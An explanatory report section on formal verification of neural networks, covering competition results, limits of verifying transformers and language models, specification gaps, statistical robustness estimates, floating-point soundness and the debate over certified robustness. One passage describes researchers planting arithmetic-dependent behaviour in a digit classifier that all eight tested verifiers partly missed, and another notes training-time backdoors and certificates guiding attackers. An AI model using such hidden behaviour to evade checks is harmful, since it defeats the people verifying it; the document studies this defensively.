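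| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Allowed inputs | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | both inputs from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | camera movements as small as 0.00001 metres | 99 of 100 |
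| Aircraft networks | 13,000 | 5 | ranges set by each rule | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | every colour value within 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

A VGGNet16 specification that changes one pixel lets at most three input values vary, one for each colour. Most hidden units then stay on the same side of zero, so the verifier has few to split, even if the network has many parameters. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero. In the MetaRoom problems, the range of camera movement allowed can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. These proofs are valid, but they cover very little of what a robot's camera would see.

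Two sets of artificial problems also show that difficulty depends on more than size. One consists of existing networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove. The other consists of 3-SAT formulas encoded as networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. The winner solved all 100 of these, which had up to 100 variables each, so a problem from an NP-complete family can still be easy at this size.

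Another entry, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties of the vision transformers. The problem set leaves out images for which a strong attack had found a counterexample, so it is poorly suited to exposing a false proof. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere in the competition for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Its score may reflect a better method, but the competition results are not enough to tell.

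### Transformers and language models

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks of similar size because attention multiplies computed quantities together and applies exponentials to them. The triangle relaxation covers neither operation.

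*Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2024), which has Kumar as one of three equal lead authors, states that adversarial training has scaled to models with billions of parameters while verification "remains computationally challenging". The study used a simple network for this reason. Memory is one obstacle, because standard verification programs keep a network's weights and the coefficients of its relaxation on a single GPU (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). Their paper, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapts two techniques that developers use to train large models across many GPUs. This makes room for larger networks but does not tighten the bounds.

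So far, proofs about actual language models concern small pieces of them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It certifies properties of attention, which determines how strongly each position in a text draws on the others, in one early layer at a time. The test on the first layer covered five text samples and 480 attention queries. Such a proof does not bound what the whole model writes. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks.

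The competition's sentence classifiers come closer to a practical safety question. One set of properties concerns recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and another concerns medical queries. A language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the sentence using 30 of them. Each property requires the network to give the same answer throughout a box containing several rewordings of a sentence. The winner proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. The proofs cover only the small classifier, and a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence.

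A whole language model is hard to verify partly because, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A verifier that can only run the model and see its outputs may have to try every one. Verifiers like those of Kumar and his co-authors also use the weights, and they can cover a whole ball of images without listing them, because a lower and an upper limit for each pixel describe it. The 2026 paper concludes that verifying language models requires input sets with a similarly compact description, such as all texts that match a formal pattern.

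## What a proved property leaves open about safety

*Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (Bunel et al., 2024) describes earlier verification research as proving partial specifications, such as robustness or fairness. A network can satisfy a partial specification and still give wrong answers. The paper adds that for most prediction tasks it is hard even to define the right answer for every input, and that a network may have to trade off desirable properties, such as accuracy and robustness.

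### What lies outside the ball

A verifier might prove that a network labels an image of a white 7 on black as a 7, along with every image within ε = 0.1 of it in the L∞ norm, where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. That proof would not cover the same image with the digit moved one pixel to the right. A person would hardly notice the move, but pixels along the edge of the stroke change from nearly 1 to 0, or from 0 to nearly 1. The new image is therefore almost 1 away from the original in the L∞ norm, about ten times ε.

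Enlarging the ball does not solve the problem. At ε = 0.5, the ball around any image contains the grey image whose pixels are all 0.5, so the balls around a 7 and a 1 overlap. The network cannot be robust at both because it gives the grey image only one label. A specification can describe the shifts directly, as the competition's camera problems do with camera movements, but a rotation or thicker pen strokes would need another specification.

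The guarantee also depends on the choice of norm. An L∞ ball of radius 0.1 includes a change of 0.1 to all 784 pixels of a digit image, but not a change of 0.11 to a single pixel. *Position*, a critique of certified robustness by Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), works out how far a certificate in one norm carries over to another. A certificate of radius r in ordinary straight-line distance covers L∞ changes only up to r/√d, where d is the number of inputs, or r/28 for a digit image.

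A digit reader mostly has to read handwriting it has never seen. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) found that verified balls around the training images covered none of the test images. For one test image of a 1, the nearest training image was closer to an adversarial example, which the network classified as an 8, than to the test image. A ball around that training image large enough to include the test image would also have included the misclassified example.

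Geng and colleagues proposed writing specifications as patterns of hidden units that are on or off for most images of a digit. Their verified patterns covered up to 84 per cent of test images. But the patterns come from the network being verified, so they are not an independent definition of a digit. One test image labelled 7 follows the verified pattern for 1. Geng and colleagues offer it as an example of imperfect data, but the proof cannot show whether the label or the network is wrong.

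A certificate can also apply to a wrong label, as with the 7 that a network classifies as a 1. Researchers can exclude such cases on test images because they know the right labels, but new images come without labels once the network is in use. An attacker may already have altered such an image, and Cullen and colleagues point out that the altered image can receive a certificate of its own.

Global robustness, which Katz and colleagues checked with two copies of a network, does not depend on chosen images but is much harder to verify. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), which presents a faster method, reports that local verifiers handle thousands of units, while existing global verifiers handle tens at most.

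### A task with a full specification

Bunel and colleagues chose compressed sensing because they wanted a task whose right answer has an exact definition. The aim is to recover a list of n numbers, x, from a shorter list of m measurements, y = Ax, where A is a known table of weights. There are fewer equations than unknowns, so many lists fit the measurements. But if most entries of x are zero, there can be a single solution. Finding it is NP-hard in general.

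The network takes y as input and returns one score for each entry of x. The specification requires the score to be positive if the entry is non-zero and negative if it is zero, for every allowed x. This gives two properties per entry, or 100 when n = 50. Once the network has identified the non-zero entries, solving a small set of linear equations gives their values.

The allowed lists have exactly five non-zero entries, each between a known minimum and 1. There are 2,118,760 ways to place five non-zero entries among 50 (the paper's figure of about 2.1 × 10⁹ is a slip). Bounding each placement separately would be slow, so the verifier minimises a linear function over all of them together. It computes the smallest amount each entry could add to the function if it were non-zero, then sums the five smallest amounts. Branch and bound uses the resulting bounds and splits the problem according to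 which entry is the next non-zero one. If all five positions are fixed and the bound is still too loose, the verifier halves the range of one entry.

The authors verified every property of every network they tested, with n up to 50. Verification took from seconds to hours and was slower with fewer measurements. Each network needs to be verified only once, and it then decodes a signal in 0.27 milliseconds on a GPU. For n = 30 and m = 15, they proved a network correct where basis pursuit, a standard method, fails on at least one signal. The network had an advantage because its training used the minimum size of the non-zero entries, which basis pursuit does not use.

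The paper's abstract describes such a network as solving its task "with no caveats". That is true of the mathematical task, but the proof applies to an instrument only if the instrument meets its assumptions. The number of non-zero entries and their minimum size must be known, and the measurements must equal Ax exactly, without noise. A new A or a different n requires a new network and a new proof. In the main experiments, the authors trained A together with the network, which made verification faster, though they also verified networks for fixed random choices of A.

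*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that if we could specify what correctness means for a neural network, we would probably not need the network. Compressed sensing is an exception, because the right answer is easy to define but hard to compute. The specification starts from the signal x and calculates the measurements y, so it already contains the answer, x.

"Drive safely" is hard to state as a formal property because no known formula generates every camera image that contains a pedestrian, or gives the right action in every traffic situation. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) observe in *When to Trust AI* that even traffic-sign recognition is complex to specify. Geng and colleagues argue that writing a proper specification on raw inputs by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the task.

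### Failure rates and uncertain inputs

Kumar and his co-authors have also widened what a specification can express. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, with Kumar as last author, estimate how often a counterexample occurs instead of determining whether one exists. They argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk. Their example is a network that recognises objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. It will almost certainly misclassify some inputs, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use.

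The method needs a probability distribution over inputs and a score that reaches zero when the property fails. Simple random sampling would rarely hit a rare failure, so the method approaches it in stages:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs and keep the tenth with the highest scores.
2. Copy these until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by random steps that never take its score below the level reached so far.
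3. Repeat until the level reaches zero, and multiply the fractions kept at each stage.

If six stages each keep a tenth of their samples and 30 per cent of the final samples violate the property, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or three in ten million.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The method found counterexamples to all 172 false properties, typically in about three seconds each. Simple sampling with ten billion inputs missed eight of them. The method also ran on an image classifier with about two million parameters, far larger than the complete verifiers of 2018 could handle.

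For the 328 true properties, the method correctly returned a rate of zero, but this was not a proof. The method stops when its estimate falls below a chosen threshold, and counterexamples can still exist with a probability below that threshold, or even of zero. The paper therefore warns that the method may be unsuitable against a deliberate adversary, who needs only one counterexample. The rate also depends on the assumed distribution of inputs. Most of the experiments used inputs drawn uniformly from the allowed set, so a rate of one in a million would not mean one error per million images on a road.

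*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021), again with Kumar as last author, proves bounds instead of estimating rates. Its specifications cover a set of probability distributions. For example, a specification could require the probability of a collision to stay small, given a model of how a pedestrian might move. The method extends the earlier work on Lagrangian decomposition by making each Lagrange multiplier ρ a function of the value passed between layers, so the bound can account for how likely different values are.

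The experiments tested image classifiers and did not involve pedestrians. In one, the network had to remain unsure about images unlike its training data, under any noise from a family that changes no pixel by more than 0.04. The detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. The new method raised the guaranteed minimum score from 5.4 to 23.2 per cent. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the proof does not rule out a detector that is worse than guessing, although the true score may be much higher.

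These proofs require distributions with bounded support, meaning that values beyond some limit have zero probability. Gaussian distributions have no such limit, so for the networks with Gaussian random weights, the researchers cut the distributions off at three standard deviations and proved properties of the truncated version. They also warn that if the model of uncertainty is inaccurate, users may overestimate the system's reliability, with possibly catastrophic results.

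### From exact arithmetic to a running program

All these specifications treat the network as a mathematical function, but a deployed network is a program that rounds its numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but different hardware and software can still add the same numbers in different orders and get different outputs.

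Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, this tolerance changed the problem. One tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed version, and both answers could count as correct.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and can be used to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still receives full points, but the result does not count against a claimed proof. The organisers acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary could still fall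 into a different category on another machine.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds hold for the exact function, from practical soundness, where they hold for every output that the deployed program can produce. To test verifiers for practical soundness, they altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on how the computer carried out its arithmetic. Its accuracy was 98.11 per cent in some environments and 0.11 per cent in others. All eight verifiers they tried, including one by Ferrari and colleagues, missed some of the planted behaviour.

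Someone designed those networks to deceive, so the result is not evidence that ordinary certified networks often fail this way. It matters most when a network comes from an untrusted supplier. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed program does not use it. Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as a fixed order of operations, but they do not propose such a verifier.

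Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that code-verification tools scale poorly to large networks.

The verifier is also a program and can contain ordinary bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an error that made an existing certifier certify outputs that were not robust. The paper reports adversarial examples for 8,682 test points that the certifier had declared robust, and presents a replacement with formally verified code.

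### From the network to the system

A proof about an aircraft network's scores does not show that two aircraft will stay apart. That would also require a model of how they move, how accurate their sensors are and how the system switches between networks. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, divide such an argument into three claims:

1. If the controller satisfies a certain property in physical units, the whole system is safe.
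2. If a network satisfies a corresponding property of its scaled inputs and outputs, the controller built from it satisfies the physical property.
3. The trained network satisfies that corresponding property.

Network verifiers prove the third claim, and proof assistants, which check proofs that people write, suit the first. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for the second the embedding gap. Their tool, Vehicle, translates one specification into separate forms for training software, a verifier and a proof assistant.

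Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. At each time step, a small network reads the current and previous measurements of the car's distance from the centre, s and r, and returns a change in sideways velocity. The authors assume that the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. The network must then satisfy

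*|output + 2s − r| < 1.25*

whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

With perfect readings and a steady wind, an output of exactly −2s + r would cancel the car's last sideways movement and return it to the centre. Sensor errors can move the car at most 0.75 metres from the centre, because the current reading counts twice and the previous one once. The wind can add up to 1 metre, and the network's deviation from that output can add less than 1.25 metres. The total is less than 3 metres, which is half the width of the road, so the car never leaves the road.

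If the sensor could be wrong by 0.35 metres, the total could reach 3.3 metres. The proof about the network would remain correct, but it would no longer show that the car stays on the road.

Daggitt and colleagues call this a toy scenario. Real vehicles have more complicated dynamics and must meet other goals, such as avoiding obstacles. The method needs a clear specification, so they do not think it can easily be applied to computer vision or language at present. It also assumes that networks compute with real numbers, and they leave rounding as an open problem. Daggitt (2025) wrote in the abstract of an Oxford seminar talk, *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, that putting verification algorithms into practice had proved harder than anticipated.

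### The dispute over certified robustness

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". They worry that an organisation that believes its model is guaranteed against attack may neglect other protections, even though the certificate does not cover most kinds of attack, including rotated images and behaviour planted during training. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search for adversarial examples, and so can attack more efficiently.

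Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend research on certified robustness. They regard robustness within a norm ball as a minimal requirement in security-critical uses, since a model that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to withstand larger ones. They also argue that certification can end the cycle in which researchers propose a defence and others break it with a new attack. Because a certificate covers only its own input, a system can compute one for each new input and withhold its answer when the check fails. However, this cannot detect a wrong label that stays the same under small changes to the input.

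Certification can also reduce accuracy, as it did for the provable CIFAR-10 networks. If deliberate attacks are rare, the extra errors could outweigh the protection. Mangal and colleagues argue that this trade-off is unnecessary in theory if images of different classes are far enough apart, but the networks in the 2026 competition had not avoided it.

Even so, testing cannot replace a proof within the ball. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that an attack can classify a network as safe with high probability even though the network violates its specification. If the implementation is correct and its assumptions hold, a proof excludes every violation in the stated set, including ones nobody has thought to search for.

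Cullen and colleagues accept that even partial protection improves security, but they object to presenting it as a general guarantee. They want developers to describe certificates as "constrained assurances tied to specific threat models, perturbation bounds, and data distributions". Mangal and colleagues also state that a certificate at one input is only a local guarantee, so the two groups disagree more about whether the people who rely on a certificate will understand its limits than about what has been proved.
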